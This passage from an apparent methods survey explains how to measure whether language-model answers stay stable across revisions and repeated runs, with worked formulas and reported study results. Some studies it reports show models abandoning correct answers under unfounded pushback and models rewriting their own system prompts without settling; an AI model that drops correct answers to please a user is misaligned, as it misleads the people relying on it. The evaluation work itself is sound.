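Suppose 20 of 100 chains flip at round 1, and 40 others then break off because of a software fault. Of the 40 that remain, 10 flip at round 2. The estimated share of chains that would have lasted through round 2 without flipping is 0.80 × 0.75, or 60%. Dropping the broken chains would give 50%, and counting them as never flipping would give 70%. The method assumes that the missing chains would have behaved like the others. That is reasonable for a random fault, but much less so for chains that hit a token limit, because they are likely to be working on the hard questions.

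*Firm or Fickle?*, whose test also has eight challenges, shows how much the handling of unfinished chains matters. It reports the average round at which correctness first changes. For conversations where correctness never changes, its formula uses 9, but the accompanying text gives −1. If half the conversations change at round 2 and half never do, the average is 5.5 using 9 and 0.5 using −1. The published averages, from 3.88 to 6.84, appear to use 9, but that value is only a guess about what would have happened after the test.

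If a single number is necessary, the *restricted mean* is safer because it doesn't depend on what happens after the test ends. It is the area under the survival curve up to the end of the test, or the average number of rounds a chain lasts within that window. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports it for a 20-step test based on the marshmallow experiment, in which a model can take a small reward at any step or wait until the end for a larger one. Over 84,540 attempts, the models waited an average of 16.47 steps. The test didn't involve revising answers, but revision results can be reported the same way. The curve also shows when the risk is highest. About 6% of the models took the reward at the first step, roughly a third of those that ever took it, which a final success rate would not show.

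Explanations of survival times need more care than the survival curves. Li and colleagues found that a sharp change in meaning from one user message to the next raised the risk of a wrong answer, while the total change over the conversation seemed to lower it. They suggest that models adapt, but conversations that survive longer also have more messages over which to accumulate change, so the total could appear to lower the risk even without adaptation.

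### Position-weighted consistency

*Firm or Fickle?* also introduces a score called *position-weighted consistency*, which gives early rounds more weight than late ones. Let s(i) be 1 if the answer is right after follow-up i and 0 if it is wrong, counting the first follow-up as i = 0. The score is:

PWC = s(0) + s(1)γ + s(2)γ² + … + s(n−1)γⁿ⁻¹

The discount γ must be below one half, and *Firm or Fickle?* uses 0.45 with eight rounds. The weights are 1, 0.45, 0.20, 0.09 and so on, so a perfect conversation scores 1.815. The first three follow-ups account for 91% of that total and the eighth for about 0.2%.

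This weighting can score a model that is wrong in seven of eight rounds above one that is wrong in only one. A model that gives a wrong answer after the first follow-up, then corrects itself and stays right for the other seven rounds, scores 0.815. A model that is right after the first follow-up and wrong in the other seven rounds scores 1. This happens with any discount below one half, because each weight is larger than all the later weights combined. Recovery therefore affects the ranking only among conversations that first went wrong in the same round.

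The ranking makes sense if users rarely challenge an answer more than once or twice. It works poorly for a procedure that delivers only the last revision, because the model that recovered would be right and the other one wrong. The score also measures correctness rather than stability, since an answer that is wrong in every round and never changes scores zero. An evaluator who uses the score should also publish the accuracy at each round.

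### When the answer is a long text

A revised essay or program is almost never identical to the previous version, so an exact-match test would count nearly every revision as a flip. The simplest alternative is *edit distance*, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one version into the next. Dividing this distance by the length of the longer version gives a number between 0 and 1.

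Edit distance does not measure changes in meaning. Changing "increased" to "decreased" reverses a finding but takes only two character replacements, a normalized distance of 0.0017 in a 1,200-character abstract. Swapping two paragraphs gives a large distance but may not change anything important.

*Distance in meaning* is intended to be a better measure. A separate model turns each version into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists. Over twelve turns, Javaji and colleagues measure both *volatility*, the distance between each version and the previous one, and *drift from origin*, the distance between each version and the first. Both are necessary because small changes can add up. When asked to make a research idea more novel, GPT-OSS-20B had its highest volatility, 0.260,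 on the second turn, and changes were small across models by about the fifth. GPT-OSS-20B's drift from origin was still 0.657 at the twelfth turn.

The prompt strongly affected how far the ideas moved. "Refine it" kept them close to the original, while asking for novelty led most models to move far from it. Whether revisions settle therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, as recovery and harm rates do.

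Length can't replace either distance as a measure, because a text can grow by repeating itself. Under the same request for novelty, Llama 3.1 8B's ideas grew to more than 16 times their original length, but by the last turn fewer than 9% of the phrases were new.

Even a measure of distance in meaning, such as one based on embeddings, can make answers look nearly settled while their correctness is still changing. In Javaji and colleagues' programming tasks, the code changed very little in meaning across turns, but the share of programs that passed their tests fell to near zero for the strongest models.

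For code, it is better to check what the program does. In *EVALOOOP*, Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025) have a model write a program, describe it in words and write a new program from that description, repeating the loop until a program fails its tests. The score is the average number of loops for which the program keeps passing its tests. Over ten loops, the pass rates of 96 models fell by 2.65 to 47.62 percentage points. This is a harder test than revision because the model no longer sees the original task.

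One of Fang and colleagues' examples shows how a small change in wording can introduce an error. The task was to decide whether a list of numbers is a run of consecutive integers, and o3-mini's first program correctly rejected lists with duplicates. By the fifth loop, the description specified "an unbroken sequence of consecutive integers" from the lowest value to the highest, and the new program accepted duplicates. The later description doesn't rule out duplicates, so the program roughly followed it, but Fang and colleagues treat the descriptions as equivalent and blame the program.

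### Fifty abstracts, revised ten times

A text is an *exact fixed point* of a revision procedure if revising it changes nothing, and an *approximate fixed point* if revising it makes only small changes. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for both by having GPT-5.5 revise the abstracts of 50 machine learning papers from 2025 ten times each. They showed it only the paper's title and the current version of the abstract each time. An abstract counted as approximately fixed when two consecutive revisions each had an edit distance below 0.02 and changed the word count by less than 3%.

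| | Default temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reached an approximate fixed point | 100% | 100% |
| Average time to reach it, in revisions | 2.42 | 1.38 |
| Had at least one revision with no change | 94% | 100% |
| Average time to the first such revision | 4.66 | 2.60 |
| No change at the tenth revision | 56% | 92% |
| Average edit distance at the tenth revision | 0.0055 | 0.0003 |

Most of the editing was over within two or three revisions. At the default temperature, the average edit distance closely followed a decaying curve:

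distance at revision t ≈ 0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

The decaying part of the curve shrinks by about 60% with each revision. The constant, 0.0070, represents the small edits that continue after the decay, about eight characters in an abstract of 1,200. The high R² (0.990) is unsurprising, because a curve with three adjustable parameters should fit ten averages well if they fall smoothly. The averages are also a poor guide to how any one abstract changes.

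The "exact fixed points" are also not always permanent. At the default temperature, 47 abstracts went through at least one revision unchanged, but only 28 were unchanged at the tenth, so at least 19 had started changing again. This is expected when word choice is partly random. At temperature 0, identical input should always produce identical output, yet the final revision changed four abstracts that an earlier one had left unchanged. A single revision without changes is therefore weak evidence that a text has settled, even at temperature 0.

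The prompt probably explains part of the quick convergence. It instructed GPT-5.5 to leave a sentence unchanged if it was already optimal, to revise only for a genuine improvement and to avoid needless paraphrase. These instructions call for the behavior the experiment was meant to observe. A bare "improve this" prompt might have produced many more changes. Fifteen abstracts from 2020 settled in nearly the same way, but they were revised with the same prompt.

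To test whether the abstracts improved, Wu and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compare the original, the first revision and the tenth for ten abstracts from the temperature 0 condition. It chose the tenth every time and gave it perfect average scores for clarity, conciseness and style. This is encouraging, but it comes from one model judging ten texts, with no human readers. Conciseness also rose from 4.2 after the first revision to 5.0 after the tenth, even though most of the editing happened early. Either a few small late edits helped a great deal or something else affected the scores. Because Gemini never compared the third revision with the tenth, the results can't show whether the last seven were worth making.

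### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Revised texts don't always settle. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt. It could draft a new version, try it in test conversations, and then either adopt the draft or declare that it was finished. The goal was a better version of the model in some runs and a happier one in others, and some runs had no set goal. Each of the 54 runs was normally limited to 20 versions.

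To find out whether the changes were improvements, Stroganov audited a sample from the runs in which the model had been asked for a better version. He took a question that the model had used in its own testing and generated one answer under the old prompt and one under the new. The same model, running the old prompt, then chose between the two without being told which was which. It compared them in both orders, and its choice counted only if it picked the same answer both times.

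| Model | Runs that stopped by choice | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 9 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Across the five models in the audit, the new prompt was better in 18 comparisons, worse in 16, and not reliably different in 42. Most of the Claude models' improvements came from the first prompt they wrote, which was compared with an empty one. Their few later changes were as likely to hurt as to help, so they lost very little by stopping early.

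GPT-4o changed its choice in all 20 comparisons when the answers switched places. A judge that found the answers equally good and picked at random would have chosen the same one both times in about half the comparisons. GPT-4o was therefore choosing by position. It detected no improvement, but a bias that strong could have hidden a real one.

The runs that didn't stop are a useful collection of ways for a measure of settling to fail:

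- Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to version 101. The length stayed at roughly 200 to 300 words throughout, but about 30% of the distinct words were new in a typical version. Word count alone would have suggested that the prompt had settled.
- Grok-4's prompts barely changed in the later versions of its improvement runs. One revision added only "health literacy" to a list, and the model described it as "a genuine step forward". By edit distance this prompt had almost settled, but Grok-4 never declared itself finished in those runs.
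- In one run, Gemini 3 Pro kept giving itself new characters and then returning to old ones. It was the Gardener at versions 5, 11, 15 and 20 and the Weaver at 10, 14 and 19. Comparing neighboring versions shows constant change. The cycle appears only when the evaluator compares each version with all the earlier ones.

The contrast with Wu and colleagues' abstracts makes sense because an abstract has fixed content and a fairly clear standard of good writing, and the prompt allowed the model to leave it unchanged. "A better version of yourself" has no such end point. The goal mattered here too. Models chose to stop in 15 of the 18 runs without an assigned goal, compared with 7 of the 18 runs with a goal of improvement. But the differences between models were larger, and three runs for each combination of model and goal are too few to say much about any one combination.

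### Deciding when to stop

Further revisions cost money, which is the main reason developers want to know when a text has settled. They usually set a fixed limit on the number of rounds. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tested a rule based on meaning. One model answered questions from HotpotQA, given the relevant passages, and another criticized the answers. The loop stopped once the distance in meaning between drafts stayed below 0.06 for two rounds in a row.

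One question asked whether cypress and ajuga are both genera. The first draft of the answer had 16 words. The next three had 82, 110 and 162 words, and their distances from the previous draft were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007. The rule stopped the loop at the fourth draft, which was about ten times as long as the first but had nearly the same meaning.

It is sensible to wait for two small changes rather than one before concluding that an answer has settled. The distance between successive revisions fell on average over the rounds, but it fell at every round in only about 5% of chains, so a small change is often followed by a larger one.

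The next table compares stopping rules with a fixed limit of six rounds on 60 test questions. The quality score combines four ratings by a model judge on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Average rounds | Tokens used | Change in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first draft | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Always stop after three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Stop when the meaning settles | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
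| Also consult a quality judge every round | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Pick the best round afterward | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

The stopping rule based on meaning saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality. But stopping after three rounds saved more, with about the same quality, and keeping the first draft saved the most. Revising had no benefit on these questions, so almost any rule that stopped sooner would have looked good. A longer writing task would be a fairer test.

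The last row shows how much always choosing the best round might improve the score, though part of the 0.115 is luck, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

A rule based on meaning can't identify the best round, because it measures only whether the text is still changing. It would have kept the broken programs in Javaji and colleagues' study, and it might have let GPT-4o rewrite its prompt indefinitely. With a quality signal, the procedure can return an earlier version if quality falls, and it can stop if quality stays flat for several rounds, even if the wording is still changing. However, the signal has to be reliable and inexpensive. Shrivastava's model judge was unreliable, and consulting it in every round more than doubled the cost without improving the answers. Running a program's tests or counting the words in a draft takes very little compute, so rules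 based on quality are best suited to tasks with checks like these.

Shrivastava's method of comparing stopping rules is worth copying. He generated all six rounds for every question once, saved the drafts and then worked out where each rule would have stopped the revisions. Because he applied every rule to the same drafts, random variation between drafts couldn't favor one rule over another.

### Settling or stubbornness

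To tell sound judgment from stubbornness, an evaluator has to vary the reason the model is given to reconsider. The evaluator can ask neutrally, without suggesting whether the answer is right or wrong, object to a right answer without grounds, or point out a real mistake in a wrong one.

Most of the research is about pushback. *Firm or Fickle?* tested six models from 2024 on 700 multiple-choice questions and challenged every right answer with eight kinds of message. These included simple doubt ("Are you sure?"), proposed wrong answers, claims of expertise, appeals to the majority and insults. When the eight messages were sent one after another in the same conversation, GPT-4o was the most stable, with a position-weighted score of 1.69, and Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least stable, with 1.25.

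Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, gave the same test to nine reasoning models. Eight scored significantly higher than GPT-4o. The ninth, Claude 4.5, gave the most correct answers at the start but was no better than GPT-4o at keeping them. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Right at first | Still right, average over eight challenges | Position-weighted score | Never changed a right answer |
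|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.7% | 98.5% | 1.795 | 95% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.3% | 96.3% | 1.766 | 87% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91.9% | 89.9% | 1.727 | 60% |
| Claude 4.5 | 94.9% | 86.3% | 1.675 | 48% |

Claude 4.5 answered correctly 86.3% of the time under pressure, but it abandoned a correct answer at least once in 52% of its conversations. It usually returned to the correct answer later. Average accuracy across rounds doesn't show these temporary lapses, but a user who stopped asking during one would have left with a wrong answer.

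GPT-5.2 initially answered 82.3% of the questions correctly and kept 96.3% of those answers under challenge, which is about 79% of all the questions. The two percentages have different denominators, so the higher one doesn't show improvement. Li and colleagues suggest that gains like this come from models correcting their errors, but they can't, because every conversation in the test begins with a right answer. GPT-4o's results confirm this reading. It kept 91.3% of an initial 78.1%, and the product is the 71.3% that *Firm or Fickle?* reports for it over all questions.

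Neither experiment includes valid corrections, so the tests can't show whether a model would accept one. They measure how well models stick to right answers, which matters because He and colleagues found that a repeated "You are wrong" could lower a model's score by more than ten points.

Testing whether a model accepts sound objections and rejects unsound ones requires objections that differ only in soundness. If the corrections are detailed and polite while the pushback is short and rude, a model could score well by judging the tone. For the question about the $80 item, an evaluator could respond to a wrong answer of $84 with "The two percentages apply to different prices, so you can't subtract one from the other." The evaluator could respond to the right answer of $80 with "The two percentages partly cancel, so the price rises by 5%." Both objections are specific, take one sentence and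 leave out the final price, so the model has to work out whether the objection is true.

The results are the share of right answers that the model keeps after an unsound objection and the share of wrong answers that it corrects after a sound one. A stubborn model might score 100% and 0%, a compliant one 0% and 90%, and a model with good judgment 95% and 85%. Reporting both rates is more useful than averaging them, because the stubborn and compliant models would have similar averages (50% and 45%) even though they fail in opposite ways.

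A neutral request to check the answer gives the baseline for measuring the effect of an objection or correction. If a model loses 10% of its right answers after a neutral request and 30% after an unsound objection, the objection accounts for only 20 percentage points of the loss. Similarly, if a model fixes 20% of its errors after a neutral request and 70% after a sound correction, the correction accounts for 50 points of the gain.

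A model with a low correction rate may be ignoring objections, or it may be replacing one wrong answer with another. Jiang and colleagues' models often failed to repair a text even when given an exact list of its faults. Recording whether the answer changed, as well as whether it became right, separates the two cases. A model that repeats $84 after a sound correction has not acted on it, while one that switches to $64, which is also wrong, has at least responded to the correction.

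## Measuring agreement between repeated runs

A chain of revisions can settle quickly and still reach a different answer when repeated, as runs B and C did in the grid. To find out how much a user's answer depends on chance, an evaluator has to repeat the procedure and measure how well the runs agree. The usual measures of agreement give very different numbers for the same model.

### One question, right four times in five

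Suppose a model has probability p = 0.8 of answering a question correctly in each run, the runs are independent, and every failure produces the same wrong answer. Six measures then have the following values.

| Measure | Formula | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run agreement | the larger of p and 1 − p | 0.80 | How dominant is the most common answer? |
| Pairwise agreement | p² + (1 − p)² | 0.68 | How often do two runs match? |
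| Outcome consistency | (2p − 1)² | 0.36 | How far is the model from a coin flip? |
| At least one success in five | 1 − (1 − p)⁵ | 0.9997 | Can the model do this at all? |
| At least four successes in five | 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ | 0.74 | Does it usually work? |
| Success in all five | p⁵ | 0.33 | Does it work every time? |

All six figures are correct, so a developer could truthfully report anything from 33% to 99.97% for this question.

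*Pairwise agreement* is the share of pairs of runs that match. *Outcome consistency*, which Rabanser and colleagues use for AI agents, doubles pairwise agreement and subtracts 1, so 0.68 becomes 0.36. A coin flip then scores 0 instead of 0.5, and perfect agreement still scores 1.

The first three measures do not depend on whether the common answer is right. If the model had a 20% chance of success in each run, all three would stay the same, but the chance of at least one success in five runs would fall to 67% and the chance of five successes to 0.03%.

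Measured agreement also depends on whether the evaluator compares answers or only grades. In round 0 of the grid, the answers were $84, $80, $84, $80 and $64. Two of the ten pairs had the same answer, but four had the same grade, because $84 and $64 are both wrong. Comparing answers is better where possible, since a customer who is told $84 has a different experience from one who is told $64.

Some evaluators prefer a cut-off to an average. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked multiple-choice questions ten times each and called a model "SURE" of a question if at least nine answers matched. This makes results easy to explain, but luck has a large effect near the cut-off. A model with an 80% chance of giving the same answer on each run would pass the test about 38% of the time.

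### How many successes to require

The last three rows of the table belong to one family of measures, which Liu and colleagues call G-Pass@k. G-Pass@k is the probability that at least a chosen share of k attempts are correct. If the share is low enough that one correct attempt suffices, the measure is the same as the better-known pass@k. If the share is 100%, every attempt must be correct, which other papers write as pass^k.

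Evaluators can estimate these chances from more runs than k. If c of n recorded runs were right, the estimate for k successes in a row is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only right ones:

all k right = (c choose k) / (n choose k)

With eight right answers in ten runs and k = 5, the formula gives 56 / 252, or 22%. Raising the observed success rate of 0.8 to the fifth power would give 33%, but that estimate is too high on average. The formula needs at least k runs, and with exactly k runs it can only give 0 or 1 for each question.

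The choice of threshold can change how far apart two models seem. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics tests, DeepSeek R1 got at least half of sixteen attempts right on 83.6% of problems and QwQ-32B-Preview on 74.9%, a gap of about nine points. When all sixteen had to be right, the scores were 69.5% and 40.1%, a gap of about 29 points. On a small set of Putnam competition problems, QwQ got at least one of sixteen attempts right on 88.4% of problems and all sixteen right on 11.7%. The 88.4% figure is relevant to a user who can check every attempt, and the 11.7% figure to one who can't check any.

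Liu and colleagues also average the scores over all the thresholds above one half to get mG-Pass@k. With four attempts and a chance of success p = 0.8 on each, the chance of at least three successes is 0.82 and the chance of four is 0.41, so the average is 0.61. The printed formula works properly only for even k, because with five attempts a perfect model would score 0.8 instead of 1.

### Few runs make a model look consistent

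If a model is right half the time, its outcome consistency is 0. But five runs can't split evenly. The closest split, three to two, scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04, and more lopsided splits score higher. The score averages 0.2 over many sets of five runs, so the model looks slightly consistent.

The size of this error depends on the variance of the estimated success rate. With K independent runs, that variance is p(1 − p) / K, a standard result that *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) derives for repeated robot trials. Doubling the estimate multiplies the variance by four, and squaring then adds this larger variance to the average. The plain estimate of outcome consistency is therefore too high by 4p(1 − p) / K on average.

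| Runs per question | Average error at p = 0.5 | Average error at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.128 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.064 |
| 30 | 0.033 | 0.021 |

The correction is simple, and it works on a benchmark average as well as on a single question:

corrected consistency = (K × plain consistency − 1) / (K − 1)

With five runs, the correction lowers a published average of 0.60 to 0.50. A question with three right answers in five gets −0.20, and this negative score has to stay in the average because it offsets questions where all five answers were right, or all five wrong, by chance. Counting matching pairs gives the same result, since three right and two wrong answers make four matching pairs out of ten, and 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.20. Pairwise agreement needs no correction if the evaluator never pairs a run with itself.

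The correction can change the order of models that had different numbers of runs, such as five and thirty, but not of models that had the same number. Run agreement has the same weakness but no equally simple correction. For a coin flip, it averages 69% over five runs instead of 50%. Reports of run agreement should therefore state the number of runs and include pairwise agreement.

### When two texts give the same answer

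All these measures need a way to decide whether two answers match. For numbers and option letters, it is enough to put them in a standard form. Free text is harder to compare, because "It costs $80" and "The price is back where it started" are the same answer to the question about the shop.

The usual test of whether two answers have the same meaning is whether each *entails* the other. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A smaller language model trained to detect entailment can score this, but it may also need to see the question, since nothing else connects "$80" with "back where it started". If only one answer entails the other, it is the more specific of the two. Evaluators can choose whether to count that as a match, but they should make the same choice throughout.

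*Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this test on advice about digital security. The researchers took 270 questions from real users and asked each of five models every question ten times. Judge models extracted the sentences in each response that were relevant to a checklist for the question, and an entailment model compared these sentences across all 45 pairs of responses. The researchers also tried two methods based on embeddings, but entailment best matched their own judgment on 50 pairs they inspected by hand. Entailment also has the advantage of detecting contradictions. They counted a question as consistently answered if the average score over its 45 pairs was above 0.5.

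| Model | Average quality, 1 to 10 | Questions answered consistently |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 6.71 | 97.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.67 | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.52 | 94.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.47 | 92.2% |
| Qwen3 80B | 7.90 | 89.6% |

Llama 4 was the most consistent but gave the worst advice. Claude gave two highly rated answers on whether HTTPS makes a website safe. One said that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and the domain's identity, while the other said it guarantees only encryption.

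The cut-off is lenient, so the high percentages in the last column are weaker evidence of consistency than they seem. Suppose seven of ten responses give one piece of advice and three give the opposite. The seven form 21 matching pairs and the three form 3, so 24 of the 45 pairs match, or 53%. If matching pairs score 1 and the rest 0, the question counts as consistently answered even though three in ten users would get the opposite advice to the other seven.

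*Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, describes such splits better. The evaluator sorts the responses into groups with the same meaning and calculates how evenly they are spread. In its simplest form, with q for the share of responses in each group, it is:

entropy = −Σ q × log₂ q

Ten responses with the same meaning have an entropy of 0 bits, a nine-to-one split has 0.47, a seven-to-three split 0.88 and an even split 1. Entropy can exceed 1 bit if the responses fall into more than two groups. This helps distinguish a model that switches between two answers from one that gives a new answer every time. Using few runs biases this measure too, because rare answers often don't appear in a small sample. The entropy then comes out too low, and the model looks more consistent than it is.

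### The same result by different routes

Two runs can reach the same result in different ways. In the grid, runs A, B and E all end at $80, but only B was right from the start. For an agent that issues refunds or edits files, the steps may matter as much as the result, because each step can have its own consequences.

Rabanser and colleagues compare routes in two ways. The first measures whether the runs use the same kinds of action equally often. Its score is 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the action frequencies of each pair of runs. The divergence is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the runs have no actions in common. The second compares the order of the actions, using the edit distance between two sequences divided by the length of the longer one.

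For example, a customer service agent might verify the customer's identity, look up the booking, check the refund policy and pay the refund. In another run, it might look up the booking and check the policy before verifying the identity. Both runs use the same four actions, so they agree perfectly on the first measure. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits (deleting the identity check and inserting it later), so they score 1 − 2/4, or 50%, on the second measure, which depends on order. Only the second measure detects that the agent opened the booking before verifying the customer's identity.

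Third, they compare how much the runs vary in resource use. For each resource, such as money, time or calls to other software, they divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean. They then average these ratios and compute a score as exp(−average). If four runs cost $10 each and a fifth costs $20, the ratio is 0.33 and the score is 0.72. They include only successful runs, so that runs that fail early and use few resources don't affect the result.

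A cruder method is to count distinct sequences of tool calls. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found an average of 1.6 to 3.3 in ten runs, depending on the model. This method counts a sequence as new even if only one step is swapped, and the count grows with the number of runs. The scores for individual tasks were also noisy, with a split-half reliability (how well one half of the runs predicts the other) of only 0.66.

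An agent that can try another route when the first one fails may be more useful than one that can't, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving route agreement out of the overall score where such flexibility is valuable. The score should include route agreement when an auditor has to follow the agent's work.

### Fifteen models, five attempts per task

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They tested the models on the 165-task validation set of GAIA, which requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and on airline tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent deals with simulated customers and can change their bookings. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier reviewers had found errors in the other 24. Every model attempted every task five times, at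 temperature zero where the provider allowed it. Reasoning models don't offer that setting, so they ran with their defaults.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. Agents often failed at tasks they had shown they could do. The published scores also use the plain formula, so with five runs they are somewhat too high, and the corrected values would be lower still. (An early preprint misstated the formula, so readers should use the conference version.)

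The agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but in different orders. Costs also varied widely, especially on GAIA, where an agent may find different web pages each time.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and therefore vary more. At least for outcomes, the explanation may instead be differences in accuracy. Outcome consistency depends on accuracy, although they describe their measures as independent of it. If a model's average accuracy is A, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2A − 1)². This minimum is 0.64 for a model that solves 10% of tasks, because it nearly always fails, and 0 for a model that solves half of them.

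To allow for this, an evaluator can calculate how far a model has come from its minimum toward perfect consistency:

adjusted consistency = (consistency − minimum) / (1 − minimum)

If both of these models had a corrected outcome consistency of 0.70, the weak one would score 0.17 after the adjustment and the other would score 0.70. The weak model would fail almost at random, while the other would mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks each time. Rabanser and colleagues found a similar pattern in some of their own results, where certain models became more consistent on the hardest GAIA tasks, probably because they reliably failed them.

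Excluding the faulty τ-bench tasks raised accuracy for nearly all models but did not reliably improve consistency. This makes sense because an agent that does the same thing in all five runs gets the same grade each time, even if the answer key is wrong.

### Thirty runs of the same benchmark

Researchers can also compare the total scores of repeated runs. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) tested ten reasoning methods on one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, and tested twelve models with a single direct prompt. They used six benchmarks covering mathematics, science, programming, general questions and sonnets, and generally ran each combination 30 times. These details come from the latest version of the paper; the conference abstract lists ten models.

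Scores from a single run could easily rank two methods in the wrong order. On HotpotQA, the best method outscored the runner-up in 77% of comparisons between runs, so an evaluator who ran each method once would find the better one tied or behind almost a quarter of the time. Among the models, o4-mini outscored Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88% of comparisons.

Potatmitis and colleagues also divided the variation in scores on individual questions among its possible sources. Differences between benchmarks, systems and questions accounted for most of it. Only about 1% came from whole runs being better or worse than usual, and about a quarter was unexplained. They leave variation within single questions to future work. But the analysis had already accounted for how well each system usually does on each question, so much of the variation within questions must be in the unexplained quarter. Runs seem to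 differ mainly through chance on particular questions, rather than because a model does better or worse throughout a run.

One of the ten methods, Reflexion, revises its answers. It averaged 0.312, against 0.304 for ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions such as looking things up. Reflexion's score varied slightly more between runs (4.40 against 4.11 on the study's scale), so there is no sign here that revision made results more repeatable.

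Potatmitis and colleagues then tried to reduce the variation. Neither lowering the temperature to zero nor increasing reasoning effort helped. Better prompts and better extraction of answers raised the scores of all ten methods without narrowing the spread. On an arithmetic puzzle, replacing the model's own judgment of its partial solutions with an exact check did reduce the variation.

Larger models were steadier in this study. In each of three pairs of OpenAI models, the "mini" varied less than the smaller "nano". This seems to contradict Rabanser and colleagues, but they compared outcomes on individual tasks for agents with very different accuracy, while this study compared benchmark totals for models of the same family.

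Repeated runs can have nearly the same total score but give different answers to many of the questions. In one of Pinhanez and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B averaged 42.8% over ten repetitions at temperature 1, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. Yet it gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on only 11% of the questions. The total stayed steady because lucky and unlucky answers cancel out over a large benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B had a similarly steady total at temperature 0.3, but it met the nine-in-ten standard on 98% of questions, including the 18% of all questions that it consistently got wrong. An evaluator who wants to know whether a user would get the same answer twice has to compare the runs question by question.

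### Agreement from round to round

When a model revises its answers, the evaluator should calculate agreement between repeated runs separately for each round. The grid shows what the evaluator can learn from this beyond the number of correct answers.

| | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pairs, out of ten | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Pairs that agree on $80 (right) | 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
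| Pairs that agree on $84 (wrong) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

After the first revision, the runs agreed more closely, but on the wrong answer. After the second, four of them agreed on the right answer. Agreement fell after the third.

As with gains and losses in accuracy, the net change combines movement in both directions. Between round 0 and round 3, four pairs of runs that had disagreed came to agree, and the only two pairs that had started with the same answer came to disagree. If this pattern held with more data, it would suggest that revision adds randomness of its own. Revising one saved first answer several times would test this directly.

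A fall in agreement isn't always bad. Suppose a model has a recovery rate of 20% and a harm rate of 10% on each of two questions. It starts with a 90% chance of answering the first correctly and a 10% chance of answering the second correctly.

| | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First question: chance of a right answer | 90% | 83% | 78% | 75% |
| First question: pairwise agreement | 82% | 72% | 66% | 62% |
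| Second question: chance of a right answer | 10% | 27% | 39% | 47% |
| Second question: pairwise agreement | 82% | 61% | 52% | 50% |

Agreement falls on both questions, but answers to the first are getting worse while answers to the second are getting much better. To go from reliably wrong to reliably right, a model has to pass through a stage where its runs disagree, so accuracy should be reported alongside agreement for each round. A re-generation control is also useful, because fresh attempts should agree with one another about as much as the first answers did. If agreement among revised answers clearly differs from that level, the difference is an effect of revision.

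Published results rarely include agreement between runs at each round, but a few give the spread of total scores. In the two-pass tests by Tao and colleagues, the spread of GPT-5.2's accuracy over five runs grew from ±0.35 percentage points before revision to ±0.75 after it. GPT-5-mini's spread grew from ±0.27 to ±0.50 points. If these figures are standard deviations, a change at least as large as GPT-5.2's, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in six with five runs.

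The spread in total scores can be roughly converted into agreement on individual questions. If chance affects each question independently, the variance of the total score is the average of p(1 − p) divided by the number of questions, which was 709, where p is the probability that a run gets a given question right. GPT-5.2's spread then implies that two runs got the same grade on about 98% of questions before revision and 92% after it, though both estimates are very imprecise.

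*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports a larger effect in a model that removes patients' identifying details from medical notes. With one pass, its F1 score, which combines missed details and false alarms, was 0.918 ± 0.001. Adding a second pass to catch details the first had missed gave 0.904 ± 0.043 over three runs. The average barely changed, but the number of false alarms ranged from 532 to 1,524. Two runs had fewer than 700, so a single test could easily have missed the failure in the third, where the model marked 150 to 220 items in some notes and five to ten in others.

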